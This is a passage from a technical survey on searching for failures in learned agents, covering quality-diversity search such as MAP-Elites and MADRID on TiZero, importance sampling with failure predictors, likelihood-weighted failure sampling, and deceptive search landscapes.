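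A pass-or-fail verdict gives a search little to follow, so Mazouni and colleagues ran MAP-Elites on the total reward the agent collected, with lower reward counting as more severe. They also tried novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley developed and which ignores severity altogether. It scores a scenario by how far its measures lie from those of the most similar scenarios seen so far:

$$\rho(\theta) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert m(\theta) - m(\theta_i) \rVert$$

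Here $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ are the $k$ scenarios with the nearest measures, and Mazouni and colleagues set $k$ to 3. A scenario that makes the agent behave in a familiar way scores close to zero, even if it ends in a crash. The search builds on the scenarios with high scores, and the tester picks out the failures afterward.

Lehman and Stanley designed the method to evolve robot controllers. It did better than following the objective in a maze and a walking task, but they caution that it won't solve every problem. When Mazouni and colleagues used it for testing, their results varied widely from one repetition to the next, and they recommend algorithms that balance severity and variety.

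### MADRID

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) applies broad search to a much stronger agent. Its method, MADRID, searches for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and had outperformed earlier learning methods by a wide margin. It controls its team's ten outfield players, while the game's software controls the goalkeeper.

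A scenario in MADRID is a starting position, given by the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. A run lasts at most 128 time steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match, and ends early if either side scores. The measures are the ball's two coordinates, with the field divided into 160 cells.

Conceding a goal would be a poor measure of severity, because any team would concede from some positions, for instance with an opposing striker in front of an open goal. MADRID uses regret instead, which is the difference between what the best possible team would achieve from a position and what TiZero achieves. Let $V(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ be 1 if team $A$ scores, −1 if team $B$ scores and 0 if neither does, averaged over repeated runs. With $\pi^*$ as the best policy and $\pi_T$ as TiZero,

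$$\text{regret} = V(\pi^*, \pi_T) - V(\pi_T, \pi_T).$$

The opponent is TiZero in both terms, so only the team being judged changes. Nobody knows the best policy, so Samvelyan and colleagues replace it with a reference policy $\pi_R$. The result is a lower bound, as it is when estimates of exploitability use trained opponents in place of the best one.

If the reference scores from a position where TiZero fails to score, the regret is at least 1. The maximum is 2, when the reference scores and TiZero concedes. The 51 references were 48 copies of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the game. Each had its own copy of the grid, for a total of 8,160 cells.

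The search algorithm was CMA-ME, which combines MAP-Elites with the adaptive cloud of CMA-ES. It ranks each new scenario $\theta'$ by how much it improves the archive,

$$\Delta = f(\theta') - f(\theta_e),$$

where $\theta_e$ is the scenario already in that cell and an empty cell counts as zero. The cloud then moves toward scenarios that fill empty cells or clearly beat the ones already there. A search took 5,000 iterations and about eight and a half days.

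Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler methods. The first drew random positions and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero did slightly better on average than the references in ordinary random positions. The second kept the same kind of archive as MADRID but filled it only with new random positions, not altered copies of earlier finds. It did about as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind, which is fairly direct evidence that building on earlier finds helped. Neither method was a deep search, so the experiment can't show that a deep search would have missed the weaknesses MADRID found.

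In about 90% of the positions MADRID generated, a nominally weaker reference did better than TiZero, and in about 70% of cases the reference scored against it. The search found high regret all over the field, though regret tended to be highest with the ball near the goal that the reference was attacking. By watching the most severe positions, Samvelyan and colleagues identified 11 types of failure:

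- Five were missed chances to score. TiZero shot from narrow angles, shot while sprinting, hesitated in front of goal, ignored better-placed teammates and didn't go after balls it could have reached.
- In defense, it failed to tackle slow-moving attackers and left strikers room to shoot.
- It passed to players who were clearly offside, and sometimes shot into its own goal for no apparent reason.
- Sometimes the whole team ran the wrong way and left one attacker alone, or a player with the ball ran back and forth without purpose.

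Samvelyan and colleagues link two of these failures to TiZero's players always sprinting, which spoils their shots and lets a slow dribbler get past them easily. A developer who saw both failures could try changing the sprinting instead of fixing shooting and defense separately.

The exact figures are less certain than the videos because each regret estimate averaged only four repetitions, and an archive that keeps the highest estimates also keeps some that are high by chance. Suppose the reference and TiZero would each score half the time from some position, and otherwise nobody would score. The true regret against that reference is zero, but there is a 1 in 256 chance that the reference scores all four times and TiZero never does. About 20 in every 5,000 such positions would therefore show a regret of 1. Running the archived positions again would remove most of this error.

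Samvelyan and colleagues leave retraining TiZero on these failures to future work. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), Samvelyan reports that Rainbow Teaming, a related search applied to language models, has already helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3.

### What the measures leave out

MADRID's grid recorded where the ball was but not why TiZero failed, so people had to watch the games to tell an offside pass from a bad shot. A broad search looks for variety only along the measures its designers chose, and failures that differ along those measures can still need the same repair.

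Mazouni and colleagues found an example in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad. They mapped runs by the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. MAP-Elites filled many more failing cells than random testing, but its failing runs ended in states that were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. They interpret this to mean that the craft touched down in many different places and then kept hitting the same edge of the terrain. If so, much of the variety on the map came from a single kind of crash.

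They also tested a two-legged walking robot with four different pairs of measures. Novelty search found 90% more failures than random testing with one pair, but about 20% fewer with another. MAP-Elites beat random testing with every pair, though its lead shrank from 30% to 11.5% in the worst case. The choice of measures affected MAP-Elites less because it also uses severity to decide which scenarios to build on.

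Fontaine and Nikolaidis reply that testers can choose measures in several rounds. Their grid had no measure for bottles standing one behind the other, yet they still found that failure because the map showed timeouts where they expected none. They suggest adding alignment as a measure and testing again. The tester can sort the old runs into the new grid without simulating them again, although the original search was not designed to vary alignment.

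Measures can also separate causes directly. Nikolaidis describes a packing task in which a person labels packages while a robot stamps them. One possible measure is the highest probability the robot assigned to a wrong guess about the person's goal. This separates failures in which the robot misread the person from those in which it guessed correctly. In one scenario, the person moved too fast for the robot to recognize the goal, and both went to the same package. In another, the robot guessed correctly but had to replan because its arm was approaching its joint limits.

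But each new measure multiplies the number of cells. The joystick grid had 2,500. Adding alignment in 20 steps would raise that to 50,000, five times the budget of 10,000 scenarios. The tester can use larger cells, but then more failures of different kinds compete for the same cell.

### Mild cells and minimum severity

Many cells may hold scenarios in which the agent barely fails or doesn't fail at all, so Mazouni and colleagues store the pass-or-fail verdict with each scenario and count failing cells separately. The separate count matters because on two of their three tasks, MAP-Elites filled more cells than random testing but not significantly more failing ones. Discarding the mild scenarios after the search makes the map more accurate, and the search can still use them as stepping stones while it runs.

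A search that maps many failures can use many of its runs on mild ones. MAP-Elites selects every scenario in the archive with equal probability, so if 90% of the filled cells hold mild scenarios, about 90% of new scenarios start from a mild one. CMA-ME can also leave a severe region too early. In an example from Nikolaidis, a search finds a scenario of severity 99 in a cell that held one of severity 0.3, an improvement of 98.7. It then finds one of severity 100 in the same cell, which improves the archive by only 1. The search is therefore likely to move away, even though this scenario is the most severe so far.

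The algorithm CMA-MAE corrects this by giving each cell $e$ an acceptance threshold $t_e$. A new scenario must exceed the threshold to enter, and the search ranks scenarios by $f(\theta') - t_e$. After each admission, the threshold moves part of the way toward the new severity:

$$t_e \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, t_e + \alpha f(\theta')$$

If a search finds severity 100 in the same cell five times, CMA-ME records improvements of 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a threshold starting at zero, CMA-MAE records 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so it stays longer in the severe region. CMA-MAE becomes the deep search CMA-ES at $\alpha = 0$, where the thresholds never move, and CMA-ME at $\alpha = 1$. A tester can therefore use $\alpha$ to balance depth and breadth. Nikolaidis used $\alpha = 0.1$ to search for failures in interactions between people and robots.

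The thresholds also help when many failures have the same severity, as timeouts do. Once CMA-ME has filled the cells in such a region, no scenario there improves the archive, so the search has nothing to guide it. In CMA-MAE, each visit to a cell raises its threshold, so rarely visited cells offer a larger improvement and the search moves toward them.

A tester can also start every threshold at a minimum severity. If the agent only fails at severity 50 or above, starting at 50 keeps milder scenarios out of the archive, so a broad search that finds 20 scenarios of severity 10 has a coverage of zero instead of 80%. While all thresholds are at 50, ranking by $f(\theta') - 50$ gives the same order as ranking by severity, so CMA-MAE seeks higher severity, as a deep search does, and spreads out only after it finds its first real failure.

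In plain MAP-Elites, a strict minimum severity can stall the search. The algorithm makes new scenarios from those in the archive, so if no random seed reaches severity 50, the archive stays empty and the algorithm must keep drawing at random. A lower minimum lets in mild scenarios that may lead to severe ones, but some of the budget then goes to others that don't. The tester has to set the minimum before knowing which mild scenarios will be useful.

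## The case for weighting failures by their likelihood

A minimum severity keeps mild scenarios out of an archive, but the archive still has no record of how often each scenario occurs in use. A kitchen robot that drops a full pot once a week and one that drops it once a century could produce the same map. Some testers therefore want a sample of the failures that users will actually meet, in the proportions in which they will meet them. They would judge an agent by its expected harm per run,

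$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_k p_k H_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the chance that a run drawn from the conditions expected in use ends in failure mode $k$, and $H_k$ is the harm that failure does. A deep search looks for the largest $H_k$, and a broad search tries to find as many modes as it can. For expected harm only the products matter, so a small failure can count for more than a terrible one if it happens often enough. Adaptive stress testing also takes likelihood into account, but it returns a single most likely failure, and the sum needs every mode that adds much to it.

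### Finding faults and improving reliability

Software engineers had this argument long before anyone tested learned agents. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared two ways of testing a program. In debug testing, the tester picks inputs that seem likely to expose bugs. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs from the distribution expected in use. The paper judged each method by how often the program would still fail after its developers had repaired everything the tests exposed, whereas most earlier comparisons had used the method's chance of finding at least one failure.

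The two scores can rank testers differently. Suppose a program has one fault that causes a failure in 1 run in 1,000 and twenty faults that each cause a failure in 1 run in a million, for a total failure probability of 0.00102. If a debug tester finds the twenty small faults, repairing them lowers the total by 2%, to 0.001. If an operational tester finds only the large fault, repairing it lowers the total to 0.00002, which makes the program 50 times as reliable as it would be after the debug tester's repairs.

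Frankl and colleagues give cases in which operational testing wins and cases in which debug testing does. In the example, operational testing is of little further use once the large fault is gone. By the rule from random testing, an operational tester would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing any particular small fault, while a debug tester with a good guess about its location might need only a handful. Frankl and colleagues also report that experienced developers of flight-control software were "profoundly disturbed" by the suggestion that they abandon debug testing.

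They also doubt that anyone can count faults reliably. Developers usually identify a fault by the change that repaired it, but many different changes could have repaired the same failures. Two groups of failing inputs that look unrelated may be repaired separately, or a clever programmer may fix both with one change. A count of failure modes in an archive has the same problem, since it depends on how people group the failures they see. Expected harm avoids this problem because if a tester splits one mode into two, its probability is divided between them and the sum stays the same.

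Their analysis weights each bug only by how often it causes a failure, not by how serious the consequences are. They suggest applying the results separately to failures at each level of severity, which would amount to estimating each level's contribution to the expected harm.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

Operational testing of a learned agent is random testing, with all its drawbacks. Uesato and colleagues looked for a way to get the same answers from far fewer runs. They tested the simulated humanoids described earlier and a car in a racing simulator. For the car, a scenario was the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers, and any collision with a wall was a failure. For the humanoid, a scenario was a starting pose from a collection of 60 million, recorded from another agent that stayed on its feet so that no pose would make a fall unavoidable.

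Everything else that varied was outside the tester's control, so the same scenario could fail on one run and not on the next. Severity $f(\theta)$ here means the probability of failure in scenario $\theta$. If the tester knew $f$, random testing would be unnecessary. The plan was to train a neural network to estimate $f$, because evaluating a network takes a tiny fraction of the time a simulated run does.

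Such a network needs many examples of failures, and the finished humanoid fell too rarely to provide them. It had fallen much more often during training, and the researchers already had those records, so they trained the predictor on the last 200,000 training episodes of the humanoid and the last 150,000 of the car. For each episode, the predictor's inputs included how far training had advanced and, if the training method added random noise to the agent's actions, the amount of noise.

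Uesato and colleagues explain with a simplified case why records of weaker agents can help. Suppose the chance of failure is a product,

$$f(\theta, a) = g(\theta)\, h(a),$$

where $g$ depends only on how hard the scenario is and $h$ only on how weak agent $a$ is. If an early version of the agent fails 100 times as often as the finished one, it supplies 100 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The finished agent's $h$ remains hard to learn, but the tester can do without it, because $g$ alone is enough to rank the scenarios from easy to hard. Real agents do not follow this formula exactly. If the finished agent fails in ways that look nothing like the failures of its earlier versions, the predictor will miss them, as the researchers acknowledge.

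With a perfect predictor, the quickest way to produce one failure is to repeat the scenario in which the agent is most likely to fail. A scenario with failure probability $f(\theta)$ takes $1/f(\theta)$ runs on average to produce a failure, and switching to another scenario cannot raise the chance of failure on the next run. If the agent fails 20% of the time in one scenario and 1% of the time in each of the others, repeating the first takes five runs on average. This is a deep search in which severity is the probability of failure, regardless of how often the scenario occurs in use.

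A real predictor may be wrong about the scenario it ranks highest, so Uesato and colleagues added variety by drawing 1,000 random tracks for the car, or 10,000 random poses for the humanoid, and running only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. If the agent survived, they drew a new batch. The median humanoid fell after an expected 33 episodes, and the median car crashed after 5. Random testing took 3,100 times as many episodes for the humanoid and 198 times as many for the car. Including the 70 minutes needed to train the humanoid's predictor, the search took about 76 minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

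The researchers also tried replaying the starting poses from which the humanoid had fallen during training. Finding a fall this way took a median of about 10,000 episodes. For one of the five agents, it never produced a fall, because the agent had learned to handle those poses without becoming safe in general. The predictor did better because it could rate poses the agent had never encountered.

### Importance sampling

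A tester who runs mostly dangerous scenarios cannot just count the failures, because the count would make the agent look far worse than it is. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight. As before, $p(\theta)$ is the probability of a scenario in use. The tester draws scenarios from another distribution, $q(\theta)$, which favors the dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ changes nothing in the definition of the failure probability:

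$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int p(\theta) f(\theta)\, d\theta = \int q(\theta)\, \frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\, f(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from $q$, so the tester can estimate it from $n$ such runs:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\theta_i)\, c_i, \qquad w(\theta) = \frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ended in failure and 0 otherwise. If $q$ draws sharp bends 100 times as often as they occur in use, each crash on a sharp bend counts as one hundredth of a crash. The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that can draw every scenario in which the agent might fail.

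The choice of $q$ does affect how much the estimate varies. That variance depends on the average of the squared terms, and squaring $c_i$ leaves it unchanged because it is 0 or 1. The tester therefore wants to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2 c] = \int \frac{p(\theta)^2 f(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\, d\theta.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is never smaller than $\left(\int p(\theta)\sqrt{f(\theta)}\, d\theta\right)^2$, and it reaches that minimum when

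$$q(\theta) \propto p(\theta)\sqrt{f(\theta)}.$$

Suppose two scenarios are equally common in use, but the agent always fails in the first and fails 1% of the time in the second. Because of the square root, the tester should run the first 10 times as often as the second, not 100 times. The second gets more runs than its share of the failures because its outcome is much less certain. If every scenario either always fails or never does, the square root makes no difference, and the best $q$ draws failing scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in use.

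Uesato and colleagues sampled this way by drawing scenarios from $p$ and keeping each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted $f$. They discarded the rest without running them, which took almost no compute. They counted how many episodes they needed for their estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time.

| | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
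|---|---|---|---|
| Car: find one failure | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198 times |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Car: estimate failure probability | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid: estimate failure probability | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

(The figures for finding one failure are medians over five agents, so the reduction is not exactly the ratio of the two columns.)

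The predictor helps both to find a fall and to estimate how often the humanoid falls, but it helps much less with the estimate. Finding one fall took 33 episodes, while estimating the fall rate took 15,000. The estimate has to include every failure mode in the right proportion, so a predictor that is excellent on one mode and poor on another will distort it.

The estimates were good enough to choose between agents. Random testing had left most of the 50 humanoid snapshots tied. With the predictor, the researchers could pick a snapshot that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last snapshot would have been a poor choice.

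### How a missed failure mode hides

An estimate can look precise and still leave out most of the harm. Suppose an agent has two failure modes. Mode A occurs in 1 run in 1,000 and does 1 unit of harm. Mode B occurs in 1 run in 100,000 and does 1,000 units. The expected harm per run is

$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.00001 \times 1{,}000 = 0.011.$$

A tester who misses mode B reports 0.001, one eleventh of the correct value. But the same tester estimates the failure probability as 0.00100 instead of 0.00101, an error of only 1%. That is well within the factor of three that Uesato and colleagues used as their standard.

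Importance sampling is right on average, but almost every individual estimate can be far off. Suppose the predictor rates the scenarios of mode B as nearly safe, so that $q$ produces this mode in only 1 run in a million, a tenth of its true rate. Each appearance of mode B then has a weight of 10 and adds 10,000 units of harm to the total. With a budget of 10,000 runs, 99 testers in 100 never see it and report an expected harm of about 0.001, roughly a tenth of the true value. The remaining tester sees it once and reports about 1, roughly 90 times the true value. The 99 can't detect the problem from their error bars, which are calculated from runs that contained nothing unusual.

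Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimator cannot have badly neglected any kind of failure, because the resulting large weights would have made its estimates vary widely. They could check this because they repeated the estimates many times and compared them with 20 million random episodes of the humanoid and 5 million of the car. A tester on an ordinary budget has no such reference. Even this check would miss a failure mode like B, because leaving B out changes the failure probability by only 1%, and the reference value for the humanoid was uncertain by up to 20%.

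The researchers took some precautions against errors in the predictor. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the chance of failure, which is the safer mistake here. For the humanoid, they used a network that compares each pose with the most similar ones in its training data and predicts a higher chance of failure when it finds no close match. They also suggest splitting the test runs between the predictor and plain random testing, and using the random result if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the testing needed compared with random testing alone. However, it protects mainly against missing common failures, since 10,000 random runs have only about a 10% chance of including mode B.

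The tester can aim at harm instead of failure. The same derivation, with each failure multiplied by its harm $H(\theta)$, gives

$$q(\theta) \propto p(\theta)\, H(\theta) \sqrt{f(\theta)}.$$

If every scenario in both modes always ends in failure, this formula assigns ten runs to mode B for each run of mode A. An ideal sampler that ignores harm would instead produce 100 failures of mode A for each failure of mode B, and a tester who looked at 100 of its failures would have a 37% chance of seeing none from mode B. But testers can't give mode B extra runs until they know it exists, and a search that ignores likelihood, whether deep or broad, may find it faster.

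### Sampling the distribution over failures

Later researchers tried to produce whole samples of failures in the proportions expected in use. If each scenario includes all the chance events of a run, so that it either fails or does not, the distribution they want is

$$p(\theta \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(\theta)\, \mathbb{1}\{\theta \text{ fails}\}}{P_{\text{fail}}}.$$

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, showed how to sample from it one step at a time. Let $v(s)$ be the probability that a run now in state $s$ will end in failure. If disturbance $x$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the sampler should choose it with probability

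$$\pi(x \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\, \frac{v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

For example, another car might brake hard with a probability of 0.001, which would cause a crash half the time. If it doesn't brake, the chance of a crash is 0.0005. The two cases contribute almost equally to the total risk, so the sampler makes the car brake in about half of its runs. Over a whole run, the $v(s')$ in each step cancels the $v(s)$ in the next, leaving the run's ordinary probability divided by the overall chance of failure, which is the distribution above.

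The difficulty is computing $v$. For a car turning left across the path of one other car, they could work backward from the crashes through a table of states. With four other cars the table becomes far too large, so they solved each pair of cars separately and trained a network to combine the results. In both cases they found more failures than the comparison methods did.

Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that uses the slope of the probability distribution to move from one sample to the next. It requires a simulator that can compute how a small change in each disturbance alters the outcome. They tested it on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and 78% of the sampled runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.05% of random runs. Random testing and an older sampling method found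 only collisions in which sensor noise made the car misjudge the pedestrian. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed course, including some in which the pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped.

A more varied sample of failures does not necessarily contain them in the right proportions. Delecki and colleagues started many separate chains of samples from different points so that they would reach different failure modes. If a chain cannot cross from one mode to another, the share of each mode in the sample depends on how many chains happened to end up there. In their test of a controller balancing a pendulum, random runs that ended in failure had an average log-likelihood of −18.4, while the sampler's failures averaged −24.7. The failed random runs are by definition fair draws from the distribution over failures, so the gap suggests that the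 sampler produced unlikely failures too often. This hardly matters to a tester who wants a list of failure modes, but it would distort an estimate of expected harm.

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, dropped the need for slopes. They used a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to generate sequences of disturbances. The procedure has a few steps:

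1. The tester draws disturbances at random, runs them and records how close each run came to failure.
2. The diffusion model learns to generate disturbances for any requested distance from failure.
3. The tester requests distances between the current threshold and actual failure, then runs the results.
4. The threshold moves to a level that the best 30% or 50% of the new runs reached, and the model trains again on all the runs below the previous threshold.

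Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the threshold reaches failure. This lets the model learn about failures from near misses before it has seen many failures. The largest test involved an autopilot that keeps an F-16 fighter jet from hitting the ground, with 1,200 numbers in each scenario.

Delecki and colleagues needed real failures to check whether the proportions were right. For a simulated lunar lander that misses its pad about once in 1.8 million runs, collecting about 1,000 failures took 2 billion random runs and 520 days of computation. The diffusion model was limited to 100,000 runs, in which random testing would have had about a 5% chance of finding a failure. After training, more than two thirds of the runs the model generated ended in failure.

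The researchers also measured the share of real failures that had a generated failure close by. The diffusion model did best on all five test problems. Adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method both scored below one half on the lander and on two other problems with separate failure modes. The cross-entropy method fits a simple bell-shaped distribution, or a mix of two, to the failures found so far. Even a good score would not rule out a missed catastrophe. A mode like B, with 1% of the failures, would account for about 10 of the 1,000 real ones, so a sampler could miss it completely and still score 99%.

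Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, included severity in the sampling. They drew scenarios in proportion to

$$p(\theta)\, e^{J(\theta)},$$

where $J$ is the cost of the outcome. Each extra unit of cost makes up for a likelihood lower by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, so the scale of the cost matters a great deal. If $J$ is the logarithm of the harm, the expression becomes probability times harm, and the sampler draws each failure in proportion to its share of the expected harm. In the example, mode B would make up ten elevenths of the sample. If $J$ is the harm itself, mode B gets a factor of $e^{1000}$, and the method turns into a deep search.

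The researchers wanted to repair the system as well as test it. Their program alternated between sampling failures of the current design and sampling designs that withstood them. They tried it on robots searching an area, a formation of drones in wind and an electricity grid with broken lines. Afterward, they compared how the final design performed on the failures the program had predicted with how it performed in 100,000 random cases.

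This comparison shows whether each method would have given a tester an accurate picture of the design. On the drones and the grid, two simpler methods gave false reassurance. One optimized the design against random scenarios, and the other used gradient descent to look for the worst scenarios. With both methods, the final design handled every predicted failure, but the random cases still included many severe ones. The predictions from Dawson and Fan's sampler closely matched the worst of the random cases. This favors sampling over a deep search by gradient descent, at least when the search is meant to represent everything that can go wrong. But 100,000 random cases can miss rare failures, and one with a probability of 1 in a million would probably not appear among them.

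### When the likelihood model is wrong

All of these methods depend on $p(\theta)$, which testers know least about for the rare conditions that often cause catastrophes, because those conditions leave few records. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1997), in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, acknowledged that a detailed profile of use is often impossible to obtain and that even a crude one takes considerable work. A profile can also go out of date, as it did when the kitchen robot moved to a new home.

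Corso and colleagues had no driving data for their left-turn study, so they chose the probabilities by hand. At each time step, other drivers had a 1 in 100 chance of slowing down or speeding up moderately and a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so strongly. Small errors in these numbers multiply, so if a crash requires three strong speed changes and each is three times as likely as assumed, the crash is 27 times as likely.

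Wrong assumptions about independence can cause larger errors. In the electricity grid that Dawson and Fan tested, each line failed with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. Under that model, five particular lines fail together about 3 times in 10 million. But if one scenario in 1,000 includes a storm that brings down all five, the true probability is more than 3,000 times higher. A sampler that follows the model would hardly ever produce this blackout, and 100,000 random cases drawn from the same model would not reveal the mistake. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that the distribution may be uncertain and suggest methods that guard against a range of distributions. They also point out that no search in simulation can find a failure that the simulator cannot produce. This limit applies equally to deep and broad searches.

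More data reduces the uncertainty only slowly. If the conditions for mode B never appeared in 100,000 recorded runs, their probability could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. The expected harm in the example could then be anything from 0.001 to 0.031. Fitting a curve to the moderate cases and extending it to the extremes can narrow the range, but only if the extremes follow the same pattern.

Supporters of weighting can reasonably reply that a tester can change $p$ without rerunning any tests. If the tester has kept the outcomes and the sampling distribution $q$, reweighting the outcomes by $p'(\theta)/q(\theta)$ gives an estimate of the expected harm under another model $p'$. The tester can report this estimate for several models and show how far the conclusion depends on them. For instance, if mode B is ten times as likely as the tester thought, the expected harm rises from 0.011 to 0.101.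 Reweighting doesn't work for scenarios that the tester almost never sampled, so a tester who expects to change the model should sample from a wider distribution than the current $p$.

A decision often doesn't require an exact likelihood. Suppose the owner of the agent accepts an expected harm of 0.005 per run. Mode A uses up 0.001 of that, so mode B may occur in at most 4 runs in a million. By the rule for clean records, about 750,000 recorded runs without the conditions for mode B would be enough to support that limit. These records can come from other machines or people working in the same place, because the simulator has already shown what the agent does when the conditions arise. But the tester must already have found mode B to know which conditions to look for.

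## Whether a broad search also finds the worst failure

A search has to find a rare catastrophe before anyone can weight it, and some researchers doubt that deep search is the best tool for that. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) points to many experiments in which searching for a variety of solutions found a better one than searching only for the best. If this also holds for failures, deep search loses its main advantage, because a tester would map many failures and find the worst one in the same runs.

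### Deceptive landscapes

A search that climbs toward higher severity finds the worst failure if the slope leads to the highest peak. Suppose a tester measures the severity of a driving agent's failures by the speed at which the car hits a pedestrian. The search program chooses where a parked van stands and, within limits, when the pedestrian steps into the road. The later the pedestrian steps out, the less time the car has to brake, so severity rises steadily up to a crash at 15 km/h. A crash at 50 km/h happens only if the van hides the pedestrian completely. But when the van hides just part of the sidewalk, the agent slows down as a precaution, and severity drops to zero. If the search shifts the van a little at a time, each shift makes the outcome milder, so the search moves the van back and misses the 50 km/h crash.

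Researchers call such a landscape deceptive. Small changes can't lead from the 15 km/h crash to the 50 km/h crash without passing through the scenarios with the van half in the way, so these scenarios are stepping stones, even though they look useless. An archive that uses the van's position as a measure keeps them, because they compete only with scenarios that have the van in about the same place.

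*Density Descent for Diversity Optimization* (Lee, Palaparthi and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with the standard example of a maze. If a search tries to reduce the distance between an agent's final position and the target, the agent gets stuck. The search can solve the maze by ignoring the target and collecting agents that end in as many different places as possible.

Lehman and Stanley argue from their maze and walking experiments that the objective itself can steer a search away from its goal, and that methods for reducing deception do not solve this problem. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its gradient is as a guide. The worst failure of a well-trained agent is an ambitious objective, since training has probably removed many of the failures that a search could quickly reach by following the gradient.

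The cyclic attack on KataGo fits this description. A search that tried to lower KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances move by move would have seen almost no progress until just before the end of the game. The deep search that found the attack used the game's final result as its reward and began with weak versions of KataGo. Stepping stones can come from weaker versions of the agent as well as from an archive.

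Mazes also favor broad search in a way that most tests do not. The goal is a location, and the measures are usually locations too, so a search that reaches every part of the maze must reach the goal. A grid of bottle distance against steering noise can be full and still lack the worst scenario, because thousands of scenarios fall in each cell.

### Success rates in deceptive mazes

Feiden and Garcke (2023), in *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, measured how much an archive helps. They generated 100 mazes on a six-by-six grid and trained small neural networks to steer from one corner to the opposite one. An agent that reached the goal scored 1. Any other agent was scored on its straight-line distance from the goal after 72 steps, so it could score well by ending in a dead end near the goal. The evolutionary methods had 2,000 rounds of 100 runs per maze, and the researchers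 repeated everything six times.

| Method | Mazes its final result solved | Mazes in which it ever saw a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (soft actor-critic) | 16.3% | 18.3% |
| Evolution strategy, reward only | 17.7% | 60.0% |
| Evolution strategy, novelty only | 19.7% | 64.2% |
| Evolution strategy, both | 21.9% | 63.5% |
| MAP-Elites, three choices of measures | 86.8–87.8% | 86.8–87.8% |
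| Voronoi-Elites, four choices of measures | 89.5–94.2% | 89.5–94.2% |

The last column is the relevant one for a tester, who records every run and so needs to see the failure only once. Someone training an agent, by contrast, needs a method that ends with a working agent. By the tester's measure, the lead of MAP-Elites over the reward-only evolution strategy shrinks from about 70 percentage points to about 27, which is still a large advantage in a landscape full of traps.

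Rewarding novelty barely changed how often the evolution strategies came across a solution. Keeping earlier results in an archive may therefore have helped more than looking for new behavior, though the archive methods and the evolution strategies also differ in how they alter a network. The comparison did not include CMA-ES with restarts, the deep search a tester would most likely use on a short list of numbers.

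Voronoi-Elites, the most successful method, keeps far fewer solutions than MAP-Elites did. It has no grid and stores 72 agents, while the MAP-Elites grids had between 1,024 and 4,096 cells. When a new agent arrives, the method finds the two agents with the most similar behavior and deletes the one with the lower score. Every 20 rounds it repeats this until only 20 agents remain, which Feiden and Garcke think focuses the search. In these mazes, at least, a search could escape the traps with a small fraction of the variety that a full map stores.

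The experiment also suggests that a tester who wants the worst failure can't choose between two broad searches by comparing their QD-scores. One MAP-Elites grid sorted agents by their final position, and another sorted them by the main direction in which they moved during each fifth of the run. The direction grid had the highest QD-score of the three and the position grid had the lowest, but searches with either grid solved 86.8% of the mazes.

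### A proof on two covering problems

Experiments leave open whether variety helped by luck or for a reason. To study this question mathematically, Qian and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with an algorithm called the (µ+1)-EA, which keeps µ solutions, randomly changes one of them, and replaces the worst solution if the new one is better. Both algorithms change solutions in the same way and start with the same number of random solutions, equal to the number of cells in the archive. The only difference is that a new solution competes within its own cell in MAP-Elites and with the whole population in the (µ+1)-EA.

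The proofs cover two classes of NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. In one class, the task is to choose at most $k$ out of $n$ items so that their joint value is as high as possible, when each new item tends to add less value the more items there already are. Using the number of chosen items as its measure, MAP-Elites reaches at least a share

$$1 - e^{-\gamma}$$

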